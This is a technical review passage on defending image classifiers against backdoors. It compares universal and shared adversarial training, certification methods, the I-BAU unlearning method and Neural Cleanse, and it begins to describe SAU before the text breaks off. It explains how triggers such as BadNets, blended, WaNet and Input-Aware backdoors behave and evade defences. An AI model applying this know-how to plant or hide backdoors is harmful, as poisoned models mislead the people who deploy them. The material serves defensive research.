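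Many triggers that people call fixed are not quite universal perturbations. Blending a cartoon $k$ into an image $x$ changes it by $\alpha(k-x)$, which depends on $x$. One can split the change in two:

$$\alpha(k-x) = \alpha\big(k-\tfrac12\big) + \alpha\big(\tfrac12-x\big).$$

Only the second term varies from image to image. At the strength $\alpha=0.2$ that Chen and colleagues used for their sunglasses, it can reach 0.1, about three times a budget of 8/255. A search for one universal perturbation can reproduce the cartoon, but not the fading of the photograph behind it. The change a patch makes also depends on the image, because covering a white pixel with black changes it by 1, while covering a black pixel with black changes nothing.

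### Why the loss needs a cap

A universal search maximises an average, and a few extreme values can dominate an average. Classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*, which is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. As $p$ approaches zero, this loss grows without limit. Take ten images and two candidate perturbations:

| Perturbation | Probability of the correct class | Errors | Average loss | Average loss, capped at 1.61 |
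|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One in a billion on one image, 0.9 on the other nine | 1 | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.2 on all ten, with a wrong class at 0.8 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Without a cap, the search prefers A, which fools the model once, to B, which fools it ten times. Mummadi and colleagues therefore replace the loss in the search with

$$\min\{L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\ \kappa\},\qquad \kappa=-\log 0.2\approx 1.61,$$

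so that pushing the correct class below a probability of 0.2 gains nothing. The capped loss has zero gradient on any image beyond that point, which leaves the search free to work on the others. A per-input search doesn't have this problem, because no two images share a perturbation.

Shafahi and colleagues independently found the same remedy. Their cap was far looser, at 9 (a probability of about 0.0001), but it still made their universal attack on an ImageNet network more damaging than it was without a cap.

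### The defence as a game

Computing a good universal perturbation takes many passes over many images, and the weights change after every batch. Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, judged it unfeasible to compute a new one for each batch, since it takes several orders of magnitude longer than a per-input perturbation. They treated the defence as a game between a classifier and a "conman", and adapted *fictitious play*, an algorithm from 1951 in which each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has done so far:

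1. Train the classifier for thousands of steps on the clean data and on copies perturbed with every universal perturbation found so far.
2. Compute a new universal perturbation against the current classifier.
3. Add it to the collection and repeat.

Storing the collection takes little space, because each perturbation is no larger than one image. Strict fictitious play would also require storing every past classifier, so Pérolat and colleagues trained a single network to approximate them.

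On CIFAR-100, with a budget of 8/255, the resulting classifier was almost as accurate under a new universal perturbation as on clean images. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, fictitious play gave robustness, while ordinary per-input adversarial training gave none. This surprised Pérolat and colleagues, who attributed it to the unusually large budget.

Later results are more favourable to per-input training. Mummadi and colleagues ran their own version of fictitious play on CIFAR-10. It balanced accuracy and robustness less well than per-input training and took 3,840 seconds per epoch, compared with 189. They suspect that a network overfits to a fixed collection of perturbations. Their set-up differed from the original, so this does not refute the earlier result. However, the other comparisons below, at 8/255, also show per-input training working well against universal attacks.

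### Shared adversarial training

Mummadi and colleagues look for a middle way, with perturbations that several images share but that are cheap enough to recompute for every batch. Their method, *shared adversarial training*, works as follows:

1. Split a batch of $d$ images into groups of $s$ images.
2. For each group, use PGD to find one perturbation that raises the group's average capped loss as far as possible.
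3. Add that perturbation to every image in the group.
4. Update the weights on a weighted mix of the clean and the perturbed loss.

Groups of one image give ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups give risks that lie between the adversarial and the universal risk:

$$\rho_{\text{adv}} = \rho^{(1)} \ge \rho^{(2)} \ge \rho^{(4)} \ge \dots \ge \rho^{(d)} \ge \rho_{\text{uni}} .$$

If two groups are merged, the worst perturbation for the merged group was already available to each group, so separate perturbations can do at least as much damage as a shared one. Likewise, a perturbation fitted to one batch does at least as much damage to that batch as one that has to suit all the data. Lowering the risk for groups of 64 therefore lowers an upper bound on the universal risk, and this bound is tighter than the one per-input training provides. This assumes that PGD comes close to the true maximum.

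For robustness, Mummadi and colleagues report the smallest budget at which they could find a universal perturbation that makes the network misclassify 75% of test images. The budgets here are in brightness levels, so 8 means 8/255. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Group size | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Budget for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 93.25% | 14.9 |
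| Shared | 64 | 4 | 93.36% | 22.7 |
| Per-input | 1 | 4 | 89.70% | 38.1 |
| Shared | 8 | 6 | 89.89% | 37.1 |
| Shared | 64 | 14 | 89.94% | 44.1 |

At about 90% clean accuracy, sharing each perturbation among 64 images worked better than per-input training, while sharing it among eight made no clear difference. Sharing among 64 may have helped because it does less harm to each image, which let the defender train with a larger budget. With groups of 64, a budget of 14 reduced clean accuracy by the same amount as a budget of 4 did in per-input training.

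Individual results from this experiment are noisy. In one series of per-input runs, training budgets of 18, 22 and 26 gave robustness of 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. The advantage of groups of 64 is more convincing because it held across many settings. The measure is also lenient for a backdoor defender, because a network that gets three in four images wrong at a budget of 44 may already be failing badly at 20.

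On 200 classes of ImageNet, training with one perturbation shared across each group of 32 images raised the perturbation budget needed to cause 75% errors from 8.4 to about 15, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The budget rose to 25.6 when clean accuracy fell from 77.57% to 72.74%.

Mummadi and colleagues found a drawback of training with shared perturbations on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They compared two defended networks that performed similarly on clean images, one trained with shared perturbations and the other with per-input perturbations. They searched for perturbations that made a network output a different street scene, and counted an attack as successful when 95% of the pixels matched that scene. A universal perturbation had to reach size 111.7 to fool the shared-perturbation network, compared with 62.5 for the per-input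 network and 19.9 for an undefended one. But when each image had its own perturbation, 5.9 was enough to fool the shared-perturbation network, compared with 11 for the per-input network. The researchers suggest that training with shared perturbations teaches a network to ignore added patterns but does not prepare it for perturbations that erase patterns already in the image.

### Universal adversarial training

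Shafahi and colleagues keep a single perturbation for the whole of training and never start the search again. For each batch, their method, *universal adversarial training*, takes two steps:

1. Add the current perturbation $\delta$ to every image and update the weights to lower the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to $\delta$, using the new weights, and set $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\text{gradient})$, clipped to the ball.

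They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table gives accuracy on clean images, under a universal attack, and under a 20-step PGD attack that perturbs each image separately:

| Training | Clean | Universal attack | Per-input PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (no defence) | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, FGSM | 91.42% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| Per-input, PGD | 87.25% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
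| Universal, Adam update | 94.28% | 91.6% | 2.6% |
| Universal, sign update | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

(Adam is a widely used optimiser that replaces the sign step here.) Universal training with the sign update gives the highest accuracy under universal attack and takes about a quarter of the computation of PGD training. But the universal attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.15 points, compared with 1.7 points for the universally trained network. The PGD-trained network therefore resists universal perturbations at least as well, and it scores lower under attack because its clean accuracy is lower.

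The last column shows the price. When each image gets its own perturbation, accuracy falls to 17.2%, against 45.8% for PGD training.

Training against a universal perturbation took little enough computation to be practical on ImageNet, with an L-infinity bound of 10. Shafahi and colleagues say nobody had a network that could resist per-input attacks in that setting. The training raised AlexNet's accuracy under universal attack from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. ResNet-101, a larger network, improved from 7.23% to 74.43% under attack.

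### Does the perturbation keep up with the weights?

Mummadi and colleagues object that a perturbation which changes only once per weight update may not keep up with changes in the network. The weights would then adapt to an out-of-date attack, and a new search might find a much stronger one.

How well a shared perturbation works depends partly on the step size. The sign update moves every value of $\delta$ by the full budget, so $\delta$ can cross from one corner of the ball to the opposite corner in two updates. Shafahi and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient steps, whose length isn't fixed, and the resulting network was relatively vulnerable to universal attacks.

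A faster version of their method tests the objection almost directly. It computes both gradients in a single backward pass, which makes training about as fast as with no defence, but each weight update then uses a perturbation computed against weights that are one step old. Accuracy under universal attack fell from 91.8% to 86.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 42.0% to 28.3% for AlexNet on ImageNet. Shafahi and colleagues had expected the order of the updates to matter little, but these drops suggest that even a small lag does some harm.

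A single perturbation has another weakness besides lag. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that it attacks the classes unequally. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, one perturbation lowered accuracy on every class except birds.

Suppose a linear classifier has two classes, where a high score means "cat" and a low score means "dog". Subtracting $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ from an image, where $w$ is the list of weights and $\varepsilon$ is the L-infinity bound, does the most damage to every cat but makes every dog easier to recognise. Two perturbations, one for each class, would therefore do as much damage as a separate one for each image.

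Benz and colleagues therefore keep one perturbation per class during training. An attacker couldn't use such a set, because choosing the right perturbation requires knowing the image's true class, but the defender has the labels. They wrote their own version of universal adversarial training for comparison and tested two network designs on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Smaller network: clean | Under universal attack | Larger network: clean | Under universal attack |
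|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-input PGD | 83.8% | 82.6% | 86.8% | 86.1% |
| One perturbation | 93.7% | 88.5% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| One per class | 93.6% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

The class-wise perturbations also change only once per weight update, yet the larger network loses only 0.1 points under attack. So a lack of variety explains most of the gap in these tests better than lag does. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the larger network still fell from 77.1% to 74.0%.

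*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a newer class-wise method that runs the perturbation search and the weight updates in parallel, and reports better protection with less computation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Proof instead of attack

All these accuracies come from attacks, and a stronger attack might lower them. A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation in the ball can push accuracy below a stated level. A certificate against per-input perturbations also holds for universal ones, since $\rho_{\text{uni}}\le\rho_{\text{adv}}$, but *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) points out that it will be far too pessimistic. The paper treats universal attacks and fixed backdoor triggers as one problem. Its method calculates, for each image, a lower bound on the correct class's lead over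 each other class, as a linear function of the shared perturbation. An optimiser then looks for the one perturbation that leaves as many images as possible without a guaranteed lead.

They also extend the result from the images tested to new ones. With $n$ randomly chosen images, the true accuracy under any universal perturbation in the ball is at least the certified accuracy minus a margin $t$, with probability $1-\xi$, where

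$$(1+4t)\ln(1+4t)-4t=\frac{4}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\xi}.$$

For 1,000 images and 90% confidence, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points. The margin is needed because the simple inequality between backdoor risk and adversarial risk covers only the images the defender checks.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train networks to have such certificates. Their method, CITRUS, is based on the observation that a perturbation which fools the network on only one image is no threat as a universal perturbation. They compute a harmful perturbation for each image in a batch, then train the network to withstand, on each image, the perturbations made for the other images and a small box of values around each. They leave out the perturbation made for the image itself.

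Adding each image's own perturbation back into training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 63.12% to 50.24%, while certified accuracy against universal perturbations rose only from 39.88% to 40.06%. In this test, per-input training sacrificed clean accuracy for almost no added protection against an attacker limited to one pattern.

The earlier methods' certified accuracy is much lower than their accuracy under attack. On the same task, Xu and Singh could certify 0.0% accuracy for PGD training, 0.87% for universal training and 1.51% for class-wise training, the method that kept 94.8% under attack. The true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between the certified and attacked figures. The proof method can fail to verify robustness that exists, and it checks five images at a time, which allows a more closely fitted perturbation than a whole dataset would.

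### Per-input perturbations that imitate universal ones

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, combine the two approaches by computing a separate perturbation for each image with a search objective chosen to make it resemble a universal one. They observed that under a universal perturbation, a few features dominate the network's deeper layers. They measure this by the entropy of a layer's activations, which is low when a few units account for most of the activity. Their search uses PGD to lower this entropy, without needing a target class, and they then train the network to classify the perturbed images correctly.

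They repaired seven networks this way, using at most 5% of the training data. The average success rate of targeted universal attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. They also compared other ways of fine-tuning, with the same amount of clean data:

| Fine-tuning on | Attack success rate afterwards | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input PGD, untargeted | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
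| Per-input PGD, target class known | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| Ten precomputed universal perturbations, target class known | 22.3% | 0.0 points |
| TRADES, a stronger form of per-input training | 2.2% | −11.0 points |

The search objective evidently matters as much as whether images share a perturbation. Untargeted PGD and the entropy search both perturb each image separately, yet the attack success rate was 45.5% after training with PGD and 2.8% with the entropy search. PGD used the same number of search steps as the entropy method, which may be too few for it to work well. TRADES matched the entropy method on attack success but lost much more accuracy. The attacks were universal perturbations computed on finished networks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the entropy method removes a planted trigger.

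### When the trigger changes with the input

The case for a universal perturbation depends on the attacker using one pattern. The Input-Aware attack deliberately breaks this assumption by using a separate trigger for each image. Its training suppresses any single pattern that works on many images, which is the kind of pattern a universal search looks for. As in the 100-image example, the universal risk could be close to zero while the backdoor succeeds on nearly every image. WaNet is a less extreme case because it applies the same warp to every image, but the warp changes pixel values differently in each one, so no fixed pattern reproduces it.

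Per-input training can still cover such triggers if they fit in the ball, so a defender who knows nothing about the trigger has good reason to accept the extra loss of accuracy. Xu and Singh warn that training against universal perturbations can give a false sense of security when an attacker can tailor the perturbation to each input.

Certified backdoor defences have the same limit. *Cert-SSB* (2025), which targets sample-specific triggers, describes the usual guarantee: the model classifies a test image the same way whether its training data were clean or poisoned, as long as the trigger's change stays inside a ball of a given radius.

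Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe *semantic* backdoors, in which the trigger is something that already occurs in ordinary inputs, such as a car in a rare colour or a particular name in a film review. The attacker adds no perturbation to the input, so there is none for a universal or per-input search around clean inputs to find.

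## Can a poisoned model be repaired by unlearning one universal perturbation?

Zeng and colleagues turned the universal search into a repair method called I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning). The defender has a poisoned model and $n$ clean images with correct labels. I-BAU looks for one perturbation that raises the loss on the correct labels when added to every image, then updates the weights to lower that loss. It repeats this until the perturbation does little harm, which is what "unlearning" means here. As a formula, the defender solves

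$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the universal risk, measured on the $n$ clean images. In the original tests, I-BAU brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 20% for every trigger. In later tests by other researchers, it barely weakened some triggers.

### Neural Cleanse solves the two halves separately

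Earlier defences tried to reconstruct the trigger and then remove it. The best known is *Neural Cleanse*, from 2019. For each class $t$, the defender looks for a patch that makes the model assign every clean image to $t$ while covering as few pixels as possible. In the notation used earlier for patches, with $p$ for the pattern, the objective that *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* gives becomes

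$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_i L\big(\theta,\ (1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p,\ t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 ,$$

where $\|m\|_1$ is the area of the mask and $\lambda$ sets how much a large mask costs.

A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the target class, so an unusually small patch should be enough to move inputs into that class. The defender searches for the smallest such patch for each class, flags any class whose patch is an outlier, and prunes the neurons that react most strongly to it. In their comparison, Zeng and colleagues unlearned the flagged patches.

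Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger patch and then removes it. Zeng and colleagues call this a special case of their min-max problem, in which the defender solves the inner and outer halves separately. Reconstructing the patch corresponds to the inner maximisation, and removing it to the outer minimisation. The fit is loose, because Neural Cleanse aims at a chosen class and penalises the size of the mask, whereas I-BAU raises the loss on the correct label within a fixed bound.

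Because the search and the weight update are separate steps, the repaired model may still react to a slightly different patch if the defender doesn't search again after the update. The outlier test assumes that most classes are not targets, so it fails if the attacker targets all of them.

### Why plain alternation was erratic

The obvious approach is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds a universal perturbation and updates the weights to unlearn it. Zeng and colleagues tried this 20 times on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) varied widely between runs, and within a run it fell slowly and erratically.

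They partly blame the search, which used an existing algorithm that computes a perturbation for each image and adds them up. The perturbations can cancel each other out.

They also argue that Danskin's theorem, which lets the defender treat the worst perturbation as fixed while updating the weights, does not apply here because the search doesn't reach the true maximum and the theorem "only holds for convex loss functions".

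The claim about convexity is wrong because the theorem doesn't require convexity. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) also applies the theorem without assuming a convex loss, though for a minimum instead of a maximum.

The mistake may come from another version of the theorem, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) quotes. That version does assume convexity, and it gives the stronger result that if several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the gradient at any of them is a *subgradient*, the slope of a plane that touches the worst-case loss from below.

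Experiments also suggest that the lack of convexity is not the cause. Mądry and colleagues trained networks whose losses were not convex either, and the worst-case loss fell steadily.

The inexact search is a real problem, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that ordinary adversarial training shares it. A poor search for the universal perturbation makes the problem worse. The case for I-BAU therefore depends on whether it works better with a perturbation that falls short of the maximum.

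### The implicit hypergradient

Let $\hat\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the search returns for weights $\theta$. If the weights change, the perturbation changes too, so the loss depends on the weights in two ways. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla\psi(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta H}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial\hat\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H}_{\text{indirect}},\qquad \psi(\theta)=H(\hat\delta(\theta),\theta).$$

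Plain alternation uses only the direct term. The indirect term multiplies the *response Jacobian* $\partial\hat\delta/\partial\theta$, which describes how the perturbation changes with the weights, by the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. The sum of the direct and indirect terms is the *implicit hypergradient*.

To find the response Jacobian, suppose the search has ended at a stationary point, where $\nabla_\delta H(\hat\delta(\theta),\theta)=0$. This equation must stay true as the weights change, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

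$$\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\,\frac{\partial\hat\delta}{\partial\theta}+\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H=0 .$$

If the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H$ is invertible, the implicit function theorem allows the defender to solve for the response:

$$\frac{\partial\hat\delta}{\partial\theta}=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H .$$

The formula is exact only where $\nabla_\delta H=0$. The indirect term is a multiple of $\nabla_\delta H$, so it is zero wherever the formula is exact. It has an effect only when the search stops before the gradient reaches zero, and there the formula is an approximation.

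The approximation can still be useful, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let $H=\theta\delta-\tfrac12\delta^2$. The worst perturbation is $\delta=\theta$, so the worst-case loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and its true gradient is $\theta$. If $\theta=1$ and the search stops early, at $\delta=0.6$, the direct term is only 0.6. The response of $\delta$ to $\theta$ is 1, and the loss still has a slope of $1-0.6=0.4$ in $\delta$, so the indirect term adds 0.4 and brings the total to the true gradient of 1.

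The correction is exact here because $H$ is quadratic. In general, it estimates how the direct term would change if the search took one more Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to jump to a nearby stationary point. The correction improves the update close to a maximum, but elsewhere the jump may lead towards a minimum or a saddle.

Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by pointing out that second-order optimisation methods tolerate errors in the curvature. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* objects that the work they cite for this assumes a large training set. The survey also warns that such a complicated gradient estimate makes overfitting to the few clean images more likely.

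One round of I-BAU works as follows:

1. Start from $\delta=0$ and take several gradient steps that raise $H$, keeping $\delta$ within the bound.
2. Estimate the indirect term with a few rounds of an iterative solver (five in the experiments).
3. Add the direct term and update the weights.

The solver never builds the matrix of second derivatives, which for a 32-by-32 colour image would have more than nine million entries.

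Zeng and colleagues also prove that more search steps bring the estimated hypergradient closer to the exact one. Their proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the perturbation, but a maximisation would need strong concavity, because the only stationary point of a strongly convex function is its minimum. A neural network's loss generally satisfies neither assumption.

In the BadNets test where plain alternation had been erratic, I-BAU lowered the ASR quickly and smoothly, and a single weight update could be enough. But the two methods differ in both the search and the weight update, so this comparison doesn't show how much the hypergradient contributed.

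### What changes in an L-infinity ball

The published algorithm limits the *L2 norm* of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The limit in the experiments was 10. On a 32-by-32 colour image, that allows all 3,072 values to change by 0.18, or 100 of them to change by 1. A 3-by-3-pixel patch has a norm of at most 5.2, well within the limit.

An L-infinity ball with a budget of 8/255 is far smaller than the L2 ball, because no perturbation in it has an L2 norm above 1.74. Good results with the L2 bound therefore don't carry over to small L-infinity budgets.

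Zeng and colleagues varied the L2 bound on the perturbation using GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and a watermark trigger with a norm of 8.7. Bounds above that norm removed the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy, so they recommend a large bound. They also tried replacing the L2 bound with a limit that kept each of the perturbation's values between 0 and 1. Like an L-infinity bound, this limit applies to each value separately, but it allows changes about 32 times as large as a bound of 8/255 does.

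The paper describes the extension to other norms as straightforward. This is true for the search, where the defender only has to change the projection, but the response Jacobian needs more care. The sign step shows that the worst perturbation in an L-infinity ball tends to sit at a corner, where the loss would keep rising if the perturbation could leave the ball. The gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation is therefore not zero there, so the formula for the response no longer applies.

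If $\delta$ is limited to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 in the same example with $\theta=1$, the worst perturbation is 0.5 and the worst-case loss is $0.5\,\theta-0.125$. The true gradient is therefore 0.5, which the direct term already equals. The interior formula would still give a response of 1 and add another 0.5, doubling the gradient. The correct response is zero, because a small change in $\theta$ leaves the worst perturbation at 0.5.

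Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, worked out the general case for per-input training. They write the ball as a list of linear limits and use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe a maximum under such limits. At the maximum, each coordinate is in one of two states:

- It lies strictly inside its limits, and the slope of the loss in that direction is zero.
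- It sits at a limit, and the slope pushes it outwards. A small change in the weights doesn't reverse the slope, so the coordinate stays where it is.

Zhang and colleagues multiply the response by a mask that is 0 for coordinates at a limit and 1 for the rest. (A coordinate at a limit with a slope of exactly zero is a borderline case.) At an exact maximum, the indirect term is then zero for every coordinate because either the response or the slope is zero. The direct term alone is therefore correct, in agreement with Danskin's theorem.

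An L-infinity version of I-BAU would have to use such a mask and solve only for the response of the free coordinates. If sign steps have pushed nearly every coordinate to its limit, almost no free coordinates remain to correct for, so the method would be close to the plain alternation it was meant to replace and would have to rely on a better search.

Inverting the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input is also unreliable, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because ReLU networks are nearly piecewise linear and those derivatives are close to zero. They avoid this by adding a quadratic penalty to the search. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, their method reached 48.83% accuracy against a strong PGD attack, compared with 45.49% for one-step training, but took 61.4 seconds per epoch instead of 23.1. Those networks had no planted backdoors, so the result shows that a masked implicit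 gradient is workable but doesn't show whether it removes triggers.

### The original results

Zeng and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training images and gave the defender 5,000 clean ones. The table shows five of their eight single-trigger tests. "Smooth" is a faint trigger designed to leave few traces in an image's frequencies. In the all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the model label each image as the class after its true one, so every class is a target.

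| Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR before | After Neural Cleanse | After I-BAU | Clean accuracy before and after I-BAU | GTSRB: ASR after I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 98.28% | 8.76% | 12.30% | 84.94%, 83.35% | 3.32% |
| Blended Hello Kitty | 99.78% | 33.96% | 12.96% | 84.82%, 82.30% | 5.01% |
| Smooth | 99.24% | 46.88% | 18.30% | 85.34%, 83.46% | 0.22% |
| Watermark | 99.96% | 6.02% | 3.42% | 84.92%, 83.58% | 2.55% |
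| BadNets, all-to-all | 85.02% | 82.88% | 10.46% | 86.38%, 80.34% | 0.04% |

Neural Cleanse did slightly better than I-BAU on the simple patch, the kind of trigger it searches for. I-BAU did much better on triggers that cover the whole image and on the all-to-all attack. On GTSRB, the attack success rate before repair was at least 95% in every test. I-BAU also raised clean accuracy on that dataset, because the model gained 5,000 new training images.

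The CIFAR-10 figures somewhat overstate how well I-BAU would work in practice. Zeng and colleagues report its results at the point where its clean accuracy had fallen to that of the most effective rival defence. A real defender couldn't choose that point, because finding the most effective rival requires knowing the trigger.

Another experiment used one model with seven triggers, each with a different target. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, but it took more than 200 rounds and clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%. Neural Cleanse detected none of the seven triggers.

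I-BAU also worked against two attacks whose triggers are not universal perturbations. It reduced the attack success rate of WaNet from 99.62% to 10.80% and of the Input-Aware attack from 99.20% to 9.58%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points in both cases. The min-max problem covers only fixed patterns, so it doesn't explain this success.

I-BAU was also faster than Neural Cleanse. On CIFAR-10, it took 6.82 seconds on average to bring the ASR of a single-target attack below 20%, while Neural Cleanse took 384.92 seconds because it searches class by class. But a defender can't measure the ASR, so they wouldn't know when the repair had finished.

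### Can 100 clean images be enough?

Zeng and colleagues repeated the watermark test on CIFAR-10 with fewer clean images. With 100, I-BAU still reduced the ASR from 99.96% to 4.00%, while Neural Cleanse left it at 99.92%. I-BAU also lowered clean accuracy from 84.92% to 76.9% with 100 images, and to 80.07% with 500. The test covers a single trigger, which Zeng and colleagues say is among the easiest for I-BAU to find.

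They offer a theoretical reason to expect that unlearning on a few images will protect new ones. For a linear model, with probability at least $1-\xi$,

$$\Pr[\text{error on } x+\delta]\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+\frac{2\,C_\theta(\chi+C_\delta)}{\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of the clean images on which the correct class fails to lead by more than a margin $\gamma$ when the perturbation is added. The other quantities are limits on the size of the weights ($C_\theta$), the images ($\chi$) and the perturbation ($C_\delta$). A comparable bound for per-input perturbations has an extra factor of $\sqrt d$ in the middle term, where $d$ is the number of input values, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. This suggests that a defence against one shared perturbation needs fewer clean images, although comparing two upper bounds can't prove it.

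The bound is too loose to explain the 100-image result. An image with 3,072 values can have an L2 norm of up to 55.4. With that norm, $C_\theta=1$, $C_\delta=10$ and 5,000 images, the middle term is 1.85, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1.7 million images.

The middle term of the formula also seems to be missing a factor of $1/\gamma$, which the paper's bound for neural networks includes. Without this factor, shrinking the weights and the margin together could make the middle term arbitrarily small without changing any predictions.

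Even if corrected, the bound would cover only linear models and perturbations of limited size. It would also require $\hat R_\gamma$ for the worst perturbation, which the search may not have found.

Zeng and colleagues repaired a larger CIFAR-10 network poisoned with the watermark trigger, then compared its error on the images used for repair with its error on new ones. The gap was 1.67 percentage points after repair with 500 clean images, 0.71 with 2,500 and 0.35 with 5,000.

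### Later tests

Wei and colleagues tested I-BAU while developing a rival defence, SAU. They poisoned 10% of the training data, gave each defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set, and used the recommended settings from a public benchmark. Besides CIFAR-10 they used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows the ASR that remained after repair:

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: I-BAU | CIFAR-10: Neural Cleanse | Tiny ImageNet: I-BAU | Tiny ImageNet: Neural Cleanse |
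|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1.21% | 1.27% | 98.31% | 0.10% |
| Blended | 13.99% | 99.92% | 92.96% | 93.21% |
| Input-Aware | 63.36% | 0.76% | 56.12% | 0.09% |
| Low-frequency | 21.83% | 1.41% | 88.04% | 85.56% |

Zeng and colleagues had reported 9.58% for the Input-Aware attack on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. The two tests scaled the images differently and probably used different repair settings. Wei and colleagues stood to benefit from a weak result for I-BAU, but one would also expect such a gap if the method is sensitive to its settings.

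Wei and colleagues criticise I-BAU for assuming that one trigger works on every image, which leaves it without a guarantee against triggers that vary. That is true, but it doesn't explain these numbers, because the Input-Aware backdoor was evidently easy to remove. Neural Cleanse, which also looks for a single pattern per class, reduced the attack's success rate to 0.76%. Fine-pruning, which removes inactive neurons and retrains the model without looking for any trigger, reduced it to 0.04%.

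The assumption explains even less on Tiny ImageNet, where I-BAU failed against BadNets, a fixed patch. Neural Cleanse, which searches for each target class in turn, removed that backdoor almost completely. I-BAU only pushes images away from their correct class, and with 200 classes there may be many easier ways to do that than the attacker's patch. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require running I-BAU with the target class known.

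*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* makes the broadest comparison, covering 16 defences, eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs in 122,236 experiments. The defender had 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. Across all settings, I-BAU did worse than plain fine-tuning, which simply continues training the poisoned model on the clean images. It was worse on ASR, loss of clean accuracy, and how often the repaired model classified triggered images correctly. Zeng and colleagues had compared I-BAU with six other defences, but not with plain fine-tuning.

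## What changes when the perturbation attacks a loss designed for the defence?

I-BAU searches for a perturbation that raises the classification loss, regardless of which wrong answer it produces. Many such perturbations have nothing to do with the backdoor, and training against them can reduce clean accuracy without weakening the trigger. Several defences therefore change the search objective. In Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), Wei and colleagues search for perturbations that make the poisoned model and the model under repair give the same wrong answer. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 96.91% to 2.51% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Other researchers have applied the idea to language models with good results, although the perturbation ball there corresponds much less closely to real triggers.

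### Why the most harmful perturbation can be the wrong one

Suppose a poisoned model classifies every triggered image as an aeroplane, and the defender has a clean photograph of a cat. Cats look more like dogs than like aeroplanes, so a search that only raises the classification loss will often find a perturbation that makes the model answer "dog". The defender then trains the model to answer "cat" for this perturbed photograph. The link between the trigger and "aeroplane" can survive because the training did not address it.

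This training also makes the model ignore some real detail, because it must give the same answer everywhere in the ball. Backdoor defences make it ignore more, because they need a large ball to have a chance of containing an unknown trigger. Wei and colleagues use a bound of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, while work on ordinary adversarial examples commonly uses 8.

SAU and ordinary adversarial training were both tested on a Tiny ImageNet model poisoned with a blended trigger, using the same budget and number of search steps. The poisoned model had a clean accuracy of 56.03% and an ASR of 99.71%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 46.39% and still left an ASR of 38.03%. SAU kept clean accuracy at 51.47% and reduced the ASR to 1.02%.

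### Which adversarial examples could be a surviving trigger

SAU keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and compares it with the model under repair. If a perturbed cat photograph fools the model under repair, there are three possibilities:

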